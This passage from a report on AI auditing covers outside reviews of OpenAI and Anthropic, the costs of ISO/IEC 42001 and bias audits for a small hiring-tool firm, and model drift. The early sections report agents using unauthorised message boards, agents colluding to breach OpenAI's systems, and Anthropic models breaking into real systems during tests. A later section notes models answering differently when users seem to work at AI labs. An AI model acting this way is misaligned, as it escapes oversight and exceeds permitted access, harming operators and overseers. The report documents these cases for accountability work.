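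OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages, so they had to paraphrase some of the others. They state that OpenAI withheld nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out in the text.

The investigation's scope may matter more than its redactions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation covered neither, nor did it cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned fixes. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's published account or see it before publication. Other evidence is needed to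 determine whether such an incident could happen again.

### Objections to METR, and its defence of partial access

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time.

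These objections date from September, after Anthropic had promised to embed outside evaluators but before it announced the details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the business they evaluate. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analysis. These terms improve on those of the October review, but Anthropic still grants the access voluntarily.

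Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators at OpenAI, worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. A financial auditor would find this admission alarming, but a company that must have an audit can't respond to criticism by refusing the next one. From 2028, the Illinois act will require the largest AI developers to have audits, although they will still choose the auditor.

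METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November. This is some evidence that METR does not simply approve what developers write, but it does not show what a reviewer with no ties to the industry would have found.

Cotra, one of the OpenAI investigators, defends partial access in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify cleanly, and that scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. Outside investigators are therefore most useful if they produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers can then learn from it, independent scientists can challenge the interpretation, and readers can judge the quality of the investigators' work.

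This fits the accounting rule that different auditors applying the same criteria should reach similar conclusions. "The risk is low" does not yet meet that standard. Cotra's argument is a good defence of the OpenAI investigation, where a careful reader can examine much of the evidence. It is a weaker defence of the November assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence and readers have to trust METR's judgement. Brinsa makes the same criticism, saying that the public got the verdict without the evidence.

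Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for the access, and suggests that Congress demand the full report. Giving regulators the unredacted version would let them check the evaluators' reasoning without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

### Claims confirmed, corrected and left open

The reviews were most conclusive on questions that could be answered from records. Outside reviewers confirmed that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together on the attack, and could give approximate figures. METR's support for Anthropic's claims of low risk was more tentative. It agreed with the conclusions, but in two of the three reviews its reasons differed from the company's, and it did not offer assurance comparable to an accountant's.

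METR corrected a miscounted survey answer, an overly favourable impression of Anthropic's monitoring, and the statement that research had not yet sped up by a factor of two. Anthropic also corrected one of its own earlier disclosures before METR had read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic ran this search itself and used a Claude model to look for misconduct by Claude models, which may share the same blind spots.

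The reviewers could not settle whether any model has harmful aims that tests fail to reveal, how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, or whether OpenAI's fixes will work. They also could not rule out deception by the companies, because doing so would require AAL-4. An insurer could reasonably rely on the findings that agents at OpenAI got around the separation between them and that Anthropic's research has sped up considerably. It would have much less basis for assuming that either company's next model will also be "low risk".

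## What an audit costs a small firm and how long it takes

A certifier could audit the example firm in six to eight working days, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about 140. But the firm also has to prepare for the audit, and it has only 15 people to share that work.

Nearly all public prices come from companies that sell audits or help clients prepare for them. Accreditation rules set how many days some audits must take, but not what a day costs. A small firm can use the public prices for a first budget but will still need quotes.

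### What the money pays for

The auditor's fee is usually a number of days multiplied by a daily rate, sometimes plus other charges. The certifier BSI, for example, includes travel, planning and reports in its day rate but charges separately for processing and maintaining a client's registration. Smaller firms pay less, but the fee falls much more slowly than the number of staff.

A small firm has to do almost as much preparation as a large one. ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, and a company must give a reason for including or excluding each one (Few-Wiegratz, *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, 2026). A firm of 15 people can write shorter documents than a bank, but it has to work through the same list.

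Staff hours are easy to underestimate. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* warns that official audit time does not include the substantial time a company spends on preparation and documents. A large company can give this work to a compliance team, but in the example firm it would probably fall to the engineers who build the tool.

Running a bias test can be cheap. The firm's test sends 800 requests to the language model, so at an assumed one cent per request, each test costs $8 and a year of 240 tests costs $1,920. Even the 2,995 pairs of CVs that a cautious employer might ask for would cost about $60 to run. Writing realistic CVs and investigating odd results would cost far more. These costs depend on how often the tool changes and how much confidence customers want, rather than on how many people the firm employs.

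The cost of fixing problems depends on what the auditor finds. An engineer might need a day or two to make the release software reject any version without a test file, but much longer to reduce a difference between men's and women's scores. Some costs recur every year. Bastion's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost and Timeline* lists an outside surveillance audit, an internal audit, a management review, staff training and the continuous collection of evidence.

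### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, tells certifiers how to audit AI management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) put the rules on audit time in a binding annex. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an audit firm, gives the number of auditor days for companies of different sizes:

| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
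|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A producer is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying products that use AI. That describes the example firm, so it would need six days. If the certifier also counts it as an AI user because an AI agent runs its tests, it might need eight. The headcount includes only people whose work affects how the company manages AI, and contractors and part-time staff count in proportion to their hours.

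A company with 175 people in scope has almost 12 times as many as the example firm but needs only about twice as many auditor days. If both companies have several roles, the audit takes 0.1 auditor days per person at the larger one and 0.5 at the smaller one.

A certifier can't win the contract by offering fewer audit days. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules. The certifier may divide the calculated time among its auditors but may not reduce the total. It must also add time for each nonconformity, or failure to meet a requirement, if it needs to evaluate the fix.

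The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's policies, risk assessments and list of controls, and decides whether the company is ready for stage 2. *What an AI Compliance Audit Involves, Stage by Stage* (2026), from the software seller Kovrr, gives one to two days for this stage, followed by a gap of four to twelve weeks for the company to fix problems.

Stage 2 takes another two to nine days, according to Kovrr. The auditor interviews staff and checks records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. If the example firm has made its bias test one of those procedures, the auditor might pick change 151 and find that it has no test file. A major nonconformity blocks the certificate until the company fixes it, often within about 90 days. Advisera's *Big guide to ISO 42001 certification* gives minimums of two days for stage 1 and four for stage 2 at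 very small companies, which add up to the same six days as the total for a producer of the firm's size.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier must do the first surveillance audit within 12 months of its decision to certify, another in the second year, and a renewal audit in the third. Surveillance takes a third as long as the first audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, so the example firm would need two or three days for each surveillance audit. Bastion says renewal typically costs about as much as the initial audit. If the firm has not fixed a major problem before the certificate expires, the certificate lapses, but the certifier can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete.

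The consultancy Elevate puts the certifier's fee for both stages at $7,000 to $20,000 for organisations with up to 50 employees. Dividing the lower figure by six days and the higher by eight gives about $1,200 to $2,500 a day. Elevate also reports second-hand figures for first-year fees of $20,000 to $40,000 at Schellman and about $25,000 to $50,000 at the certifiers BSI and DNV. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost*, also from a seller, estimates that most small and mid-sized organisations spend $15,000 to $60,000 on their first certification.

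### SOC 2 reports

For a SOC 2 report, the firm chooses which services and subjects to cover, writes down its controls and hires an accounting firm. If it needs a report quickly, it can buy a Type 1, which covers a single date. A Type 2 report commonly covers three to twelve months, and the auditor then needs time to finish testing and write the report.

No reliable public price exists for either type of SOC 2 report at a 15-person firm, because SOC 2 has no equivalent of ISO's table of auditor days. Schellman's *How Much Will Your Audit Cost?* (2023) describes a business that performs more than 1,500 SOC examinations a year, usually for a fixed fee, but it gives no prices. The fee depends on the number of applications, locations and people involved, and an urgent deadline can raise it.

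Schellman warns that some auditors quote a low fee and then make up the difference through contract amendments. Schellman charges more than many smaller competitors, so it has an interest in saying this, but a small firm can protect itself by asking each bidder what would increase the price.

The firm should also ask its customers which type they will accept. A Type 1 report can help close an urgent sale, but if the customer then asks for a Type 2 report, the firm will have paid for two examinations.

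### New York bias audits

A New York bias audit is much cheaper because the auditor only has to calculate the required figures. BABL AI's *NYC Bias Audit* reports that the audit takes two to three weeks on average once the auditor has all the documents. If customers' data is incomplete, collecting the rest could take longer than the audit.

In *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, Langley (2026) advertises a flat fee of $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Langley, who works for the company that charges these fees, puts complex audits by large firms in the low to middle five figures. DLA Piper cites a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. At that rate, two days of fines for a single violation would total $3,000, more than the cheapest audit, although the employer would pay them, not the example firm.

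Langley lists estimating applicants' sex, race or ethnicity as extra work that can raise the price. The firm should not pay for this, because the city does not let auditors use inferred data. The firm would do better to help employers ask applicants to volunteer this information.

### AIUC-1 certificates

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists agents that score job candidates among the systems the certificate can cover. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the example firm could probably apply even though its tool only ranks applicants. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* says a company does not need ISO/IEC 42001 before applying, and may be able to reuse controls from its existing AI programme.

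The company and its auditor agree on which product to assess and collect evidence about its controls. The product then goes through technical tests, including attempts to make it misbehave. The auditor writes a report and AIUC issues the certificate. Fin estimates that the whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months. There is no reliable public price, and the firm should ask whether a quote includes these recurring tests.

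Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders argue that it has a reason to be strict because it would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This argument is reasonable for insured risks, but less reassuring for a rejected job applicant whose loss the policy may not cover. None of the certificate's six risk areas is devoted to discrimination, so an employer should check whether the audit report covers it.

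### Why records set the calendar

Elevate's *ISO 42001 Certification* estimates that most organisations take 4 to 9 months to get certified, and Kovrr estimates 6 to 12. The auditor works for only a week or two of that time. If a control requires a quarterly check, the company needs a few quarters to show that it follows the rule. Kovrr says slow paperwork rarely causes the wait.

If the example firm began saving its test files on 1 September, it could get a Type 1 report on the control that month. At about 20 changes a month, a Type 2 report for September to November could cover about 60 changes. A report on a full year would have to wait until the following September, even if the firm paid for more auditors, because it would not have a year of records until then.

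According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it is fully operational if it has suitable procedures and can provide evidence of them. This helps a startup that needs a certificate to win its first customers, but the certificate does not prove that the procedures have worked for a year.

### A first-year budget for the example firm

The budget below covers ISO/IEC 42001 certification and one New York bias audit. It leaves out SOC 2 and AIUC-1 because any price for them would be a guess. The price range for the gap assessment, a comparison of the firm's current practices with the standard, comes from CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost Breakdown by Line Item*. CertBetter does not state a currency, so the budget assumes US dollars.

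In both the low and high cases, the firm has one tool, no existing security certificate and 15 employees, all of whom are in scope. Both cases value a day of staff time at $500, including overheads. In the low case, the firm already saves its test files and the auditor finds few problems. In the high case, the firm starts with few written procedures.

| Cost | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
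| Gap assessment | $1,500 | $6,000 | CertBetter's range |
| Writing procedures and organising records | $10,000 | $22,500 | 20 or 45 staff days |
| Internal audit and management review | $2,500 | $7,000 | 5 staff days; the high case adds a consultant for 3 days at $1,500 |
| Certifier's fee | $7,000 | $20,000 | Elevate's range, for 6 or 8 auditor days |
| Staff time during the audit | $6,000 | $8,000 | 2 staff days for each auditor day |
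| Fixing problems | $1,500 | $12,500 | 3 or 20 staff days; the high case adds an auditor day at $2,500 |
| Compliance software | $0 | $8,000 | The low case uses the firm's existing task tracker |
| New York bias audit | $2,950 | $20,000 | A fee of $1,950 or $15,000, plus 2 or 10 staff days |
| **Total** | **$31,450** | **$104,000** | 42 or 96 staff days |

The certifier receives about a fifth of either total. Staff time makes up two thirds of the low total and almost half of the high one. These shares depend on the assumptions, but they are consistent with Kovrr's observation that most of the cost comes from assembling evidence. The estimate of staff time is the least certain part of the budget. If a staff day cost $800 instead of $500, the high total would rise to about $133,000.

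The certifier may not carry out the internal audit for its own client, or advise the client on managing AI. The firm therefore needs either a consultant or an employee who can check other people's work. Finding such an employee could be difficult in a small team, because the person who knows the testing process best is probably the one who runs it.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Gap assessment and choice of scope | January | January |
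| Write procedures and build up records | February to April | February to July |
| New York bias audit | March | October |
| Internal audit and management review | May | August |
| Stage 1 | Early June | Early September |
| Stage 2 | Early July | Early November |
| Fix problems and receive the certificate | End of July | End of December |

If the firm needed the full 90 days to fix a major problem, the high case would run into February. Records the firm cannot show the auditor could also cause a delay. NABCB's rules require the certifier to ask about confidential material beforehand, and to postpone the audit if it cannot audit properly without that material. So the firm should check early whether its contract with the model supplier lets it share the supplier's documents.

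The second year should cost less, about $15,000 in the low case and $58,000 in the high case. These totals assume that surveillance costs a third of the original fee, staff spend half as much time, and the costs of software, the consultant and the New York audit stay the same.

### The dispute over the EU's cost estimates

A similar disagreement about what to count arose when the EU was drafting the AI Act. In a 2021 cost study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and its partners estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

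The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study to argue that a small business with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS replied that the critics had treated an extreme case as typical. Many companies already had a quality management system, and the study's highest figures applied to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

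The Commission's own estimate was much lower, at about €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the final Act differs from the draft and some of its technical standards are still unfinished. CEPS was right that the cost depends on what a firm already has in place, but a 15-person startup is more likely than a large manufacturer to lack a quality management system.

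### Ways to spend less

A firm can shorten the audit by reducing its scope. The AIQI Consortium says a single department can seek certification. If only 10 of the example firm's 15 people counted, the audit would take 5 or 6.5 days instead of 6 or 8, saving about $1,200 to $3,750 at the day rates above. But the scope must include every significant process and risk connected with the AI system. The firm could reasonably leave out its sales staff, but not the engineers who release urgent fixes at weekends, since one of the four exceptions came from such a fix.

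**A firm can reuse evidence from a security audit.** Kovrr says a company with a mature security programme can often get certified in three or four months. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* describes a healthcare company in Brisbane that paid $35,000 to add ISO/IEC 42001 to its two existing ISO certificates, and estimates that a similar company without them would have paid $70,000 to $90,000. This is one seller's example, but some saving is plausible because the standards share a structure. The security records will cover access to the release log, for example, but not how the tool ranks women.

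The firm could also have both management systems audited together. Under the 2019 version of an international rule quoted by European Accreditation, the certifier adds up the days calculated for each standard before making any reduction. A questioner on the same website assumes that the maximum reduction is 20%. If the firm's security audit also needed six days, a full reduction would bring the total from 12 days to 9.6. The firm should ask whether the reduction applies to the AI part, because ISO/IEC 42006 does not let certifiers cut the time it requires.

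A small firm can use its suppliers' reports. The company that provides its language model has probably paid for a SOC 2 report already, so the firm does not need to check the same controls again. This saves little on the parts the firm built itself.

A small firm can join a shared testing scheme, where it gets help from specialists and can learn from other participants' tests. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 16 testing companies with 17 organisations that used generative AI, and the organisers published what they learned. However, the result is a technical test of one application, not a certificate or an auditor's opinion, and an employer may still want one of those.

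The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for small providers in proportion to the provider's size. This does not help the example firm, because hiring tools go through internal control and the firm pays no such fee. Small companies also generally get free access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under an authority's supervision. They can use a simpler form for their technical documentation, which saves time but might leave out details that a later auditor needs.

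A firm should be suspicious of a consultant who promises an easier audit with a particular certifier. NABCB's rules require certifiers to act against such claims. They also forbid certifiers from suggesting that certification would be faster or cheaper with a particular consultant.

### When a small firm gains little

An audit is hard to justify if no customer has asked for one. Zeltser writes that the clearest reason for a company to seek an AIUC-1 certificate is that buyers want it, though it can also help build trust earlier. Konrad reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (2025) that founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched in July 2025.

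If each new contract earns the example firm $10,000 a year after costs, the firm would need four extra contracts to recover its first-year spending in the low case and eleven in the high case. The calculation is easy if two large customers refuse to renew without a certificate. If the firm only hopes that a badge on its website will attract buyers, it would probably do better to spend the money on improving its tests.

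Customers may also ask for the wrong report, since Schellman finds that some request a particular one without fully understanding the alternatives. An employer that asks for SOC 2 because it worries about sex discrimination would learn more from the paired-CV results and a table of its own applicants. The firm can share both without hiring an auditor, although the employer would have to trust the firm's figures or check some of them itself.

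If several employers want independent confirmation that the firm tests every change, the firm could buy an audit of that promise alone. No price list covers such an audit, so this rough estimate is based on the earlier worked example. The auditor might need two days to plan and agree the terms, one to compare the release lists, three to examine 25 files, one to repeat five tests, one to follow up the exceptions, and two to write and review the report. At $1,200 to $2,500 a day, those ten days would cost $12,000 to $25,000.

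An accounting firm might charge more, and the audited firm would still need complete records for the period. But it would not have to build a management system first, and the report would cover what its customers had asked about. For the example firm, this report and a New York bias audit are probably better first purchases than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, unless an important customer insists on the certificate.

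## How long an audit result holds when the system changes

A test result applies to the version that the auditor tested, and an opinion on controls applies to the period whose records the auditor examined. The example firm now has one of each. The auditor found that version 240 would give noticeably different scores to the two CVs in fewer than 1% of the pairs in a large collection, and concluded that the firm had tested all but four of its 2026 changes before release.

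The opinion on 2026 will stay true whatever the firm does later, but an employer who signs a contract in June 2027 wants to know what the firm is doing at that time. After a SOC 2 period ends, companies often cover the gap with a letter in which managers state that nothing important has changed. The auditor does not sign this letter, so the employer has only the company's word.

The finding about version 240 also stays true, but employers use that version only until the firm releases the next one, usually within a working day or two. Whether they can still rely on the finding depends on what has changed since, which the firm may not know. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a claim "bound" if later readers can work out exactly which configuration of a system it describes. An unbound claim may be correct about some configuration, but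 nobody can tell whether that is the one now in use. The firm can keep an exact copy of its own code and prompts, but it knows the rented model only by the name its supplier uses.

### What can change under the same name

| What changes | Example at the firm | Does the firm's release log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier retrains the model or compresses it to save money | No, unless the firm itself switches models |
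| Prompts | The firm tells the model to ignore gaps in employment | Yes, but not if the supplier edits hidden instructions of its own |
| Retrieved data | The tool looks up a newer list of nursing qualifications | Only if the firm logs data updates as releases |
| Connected tools | A new program for reading PDFs drops the dates of part-time jobs | Yes, if the firm installed it |
| Safety filters | The supplier's filter starts blocking CVs that mention weapons, including those of former soldiers | No |
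| Users | A school starts using a tool that the auditor tested on CVs for other jobs | No |

A supplier can change a model enough for ordinary users to notice. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

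New users can matter even if the software stays the same, both because they submit different CVs and because a model may respond to who they appear to be. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave leading models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab.

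### How often hosted models change without notice

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared the average over 24 hours with the average over the next 24. They reported a change only if the difference was large and far outside that model's normal range.

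They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the 189 hosted models. All but three were to models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nebius, one of the two that replied, added that it makes changes regularly.

Hosted models averaged 0.86 changes each per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about 58% of hosted models would change at least once between two yearly audits. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, so an auditor should not apply the average to a particular provider.

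Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory trials the test could detect a single step of extra training. But it cannot tell whether a change came from new weights or new hardware, and only 23% of the hosted models the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, returned the probabilities it needs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the words a model outputs. It uses short inputs to which the model gives two different first words about equally often, even with its randomness setting at zero. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two words disappears. The researchers checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. That is about 2.4 changes per model per year, nearly three times the rate in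 the 2025 study, though measured over a much shorter period.

The provider's public changelog confirmed one of the eight. Together AI had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who looked only at the name in its own software would have missed the change. Suppliers can also miss their own changes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company noticed, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

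A dated model name gives less assurance than it seems to that the system hasn't changed. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that is supposed to identify the set-up that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, account and settings throughout. Each of the four dated models they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes, including 129 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

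The 2025 monitoring study followed that same dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its behaviour. The periods differ, but the most likely explanation is that many set-ups give almost the same answers. A new code is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves differently. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means and now marks it as deprecated, so an auditor should not treat an unchanged code as proof that a model is the same.

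The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a hosted model with a trusted copy on the tester's own computer, so it works only if the tester can get the weights. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of ordinary output, such as word counts and the share of long words, so a company can use text it has already collected.

None of these tests measures bias. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that compressing or retraining a model might accidentally introduce biases, but after a change alarm the firm would still have to check for them. The example firm could get a more relevant alarm by scoring the same 50 CVs every night, for about $180 a year. If the scores changed when the firm hadn't released an update, it would know to ask its supplier and repeat the bias test.

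### When a change calls for a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of such changes.

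The same recital exempts systems that keep learning after release, if the provider decided on the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. The example firm's staff change its tool, which does not learn by itself, so the firm would have to show that it planned those changes or that they affected neither compliance nor purpose.

It is unclear how precise a plan must be. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) asks whether a provider that knew the limits of a gradual drift but not its direction has "foreseen" it, and notes that the European Commission has not answered. The Act also does not specify how much a change must affect compliance.

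Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition of a substantial modification to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and adds video analysis, these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification. A customer that changes a system this much may become its provider, with a provider's legal duties.

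Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Schnurr concludes that the classification depends heavily on what the original assessment anticipated, so providers can choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. The example firm assesses its own tool, so it could write a very broad plan without needing an outsider's approval.

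A manufacturer of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the plan's two main parts as the kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make and the methods it will use to make them while keeping the device safe and effective. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

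The manufacturer generally has to apply again for a change outside the plan if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Whether an effect would be significant is a matter of judgement, and it can also be unclear which changes the plan covers. If a plan allows retraining on data from "similar hospitals", someone has to decide which hospitals are similar.

ISO's rules concern the organisation rather than the product. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, a certified company must promptly tell its certifier about anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard it is certified against. Examples include new owners, a wider scope and major changes to its processes. The certifier can then bring an audit forward. If the example firm followed its own procedure when replacing its rented model, it might reasonably decide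 it had nothing to report, even though every applicant's score could change.

The Cloud Security Alliance expects an independent assessment at least once a year and another after "significant changes", and leaves the auditor to judge which changes are significant. New York's rule for hiring tools requires an audit from the past year whether or not the tool has changed. This avoids the ambiguity, but it also lets an employer replace the whole model the day after an audit and rely on the old result for 12 months.

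Software could apply a stricter rule. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not say how much confidence a conformity assessment should give or when it expires. It proposes calculating a digital fingerprint of the system's configuration and treating any change to it as a substantial modification. This would settle which changes are substantial, but would include even a spelling correction in a prompt. The fingerprint would also miss an unannounced change to a supplier's model, because the firm can include only the model's name, not its weights.

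A change can matter to customers even if no rule requires a new assessment. Suppose a prompt edit raises the average score from 61 to 66 for both men and women. The system would still pass the firm's bias test, but an employer that shortlists everyone above 70 would shortlist many more candidates. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about permitted changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, but not about every update, because too many notices would be as useless as none.

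### Ways to keep a result current

An auditor can examine how the firm handles changes instead of testing each version, much as in the audit of the 2026 releases. The auditor can also check who decides how risky a change is and which tests follow. If the process worked all year, employers have some reason to trust the next version. But a firm can follow the process perfectly and still use a poor test. The process can also fail at the first step, if an engineer in a hurry labels a risky change as minor and it is never tested.

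The firm can save work by retesting only what a change affects. It lists the parts of the tool that each audit finding depends on, and when a part changes, it repeats the tests for the findings that depend on it. But the list may miss a dependency. For example, a new PDF reader that drops the dates of part-time jobs could lower many women's scores, yet few people would expect a PDF reader to affect a finding about sex discrimination.

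Separate systems can affect each other in the same way. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Although neither system has had a substantial modification, the second may then work less well because its makers tested it with the old ratings.

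Fixed regression tests run the same inputs on every version, which makes versions easy to compare. The example firm's 400 pairs of CVs are one such test. After a year, though, its engineers will know those CVs well. If a version that should fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the engineers reword the prompt slightly and retry after each failure, the chance of a pass within five attempts is 41%. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping a second set of CVs secret and by counting the failed attempts. A fixed test also becomes less relevant as the jobs and applicants change.

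Tests at regular intervals, such as the quarterly ones that AIUC-1 requires, don't depend on anyone noticing a change. But the example firm makes about 60 changes in a quarter, and a fault that appears at a random time would last about six weeks on average before the next test. A tester who came in July and October would have missed all three untested versions from August.

Continuous evidence can shorten that delay to a day or less. FedRAMP 20x, a newer route through the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, asks providers for machine-readable evidence that automated checks keep up to date. The example firm's release software could similarly publish a small file for each version, giving the version number, the model's name, the time of the test and the average scores. A customer's software could then raise an alarm if a file were missing, and would have caught the first August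 lapse on the day it happened.

Automated checks cover only what software can measure. They can also keep reporting "pass" after they stop testing the right thing, for instance if somebody leaves them pointed at an old version of the system. An auditor therefore has to test the checks, and test them again when the firm changes them. Someone also has to respond when the checks flag a problem.

The last option is a certificate that lapses when its assumptions stop being true. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would be downgraded until an auditor has reviewed the change. Aviation authorities similarly require an organisation to ask for an amended approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

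A certificate meant to lapse when the system changes can wrongly stay in force if nobody detects the change, or if the company delays reporting it to avoid losing the certificate. If the conditions are too strict, the certificate will lapse so often that buyers stop paying attention. Customers may also keep an old PDF and never check whether the certificate is still valid. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change to an AI system should require an auditor to look again.

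### The example firm's next 240 changes

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that for each change, providers record the date, the person responsible, the stage of the system's life and the reason, and ask whether the change is a substantial modification. The firm can also log which part of the tool changed and which audit findings depend on that part.

Suppose the firm again releases 240 changes in 2027. Of these, 168 affect only things like billing and page layout, 48 edit the prompts or scoring rules, 20 refresh the data the tool looks up, and four replace the rented model. The firm also sells the tool to a group of schools, but the sale does not appear in the release log because the software stays the same.

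The opinion on the firm's testing in 2026 still holds after all these changes, but it doesn't cover whether the firm kept testing in 2027. The table shows how they affect the finding about version 240, which the auditor based on CVs for office, nursing and driving jobs.

| Change | Can customers still rely on the old finding? | What the firm needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit: the model now ignores gaps in employment | Only after a partial retest | Run a new random sample of 299 pairs, and add pairs in which one CV has a career break |
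| Data refresh: a new list of nursing qualifications | Yes for office and driving jobs; nursing needs a retest | Retest the nursing CVs, and score some of the others to confirm that nothing moved |
| Swap of the rented model | No, it lapses | Repeat the whole measurement, including the auditor's check of the customer version |
| Sale to schools | Yes for existing customers, but it never covered teachers | Write CVs for teaching jobs and test them before the schools start using the tool |

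The finding still holds after the 168 changes to billing and layout if the firm has classified them correctly. The firm can check this by scoring the same 50 CVs before and after each release. The scores should match, apart from the small variation that a language model always shows. If they don't, the firm has misclassified the change.

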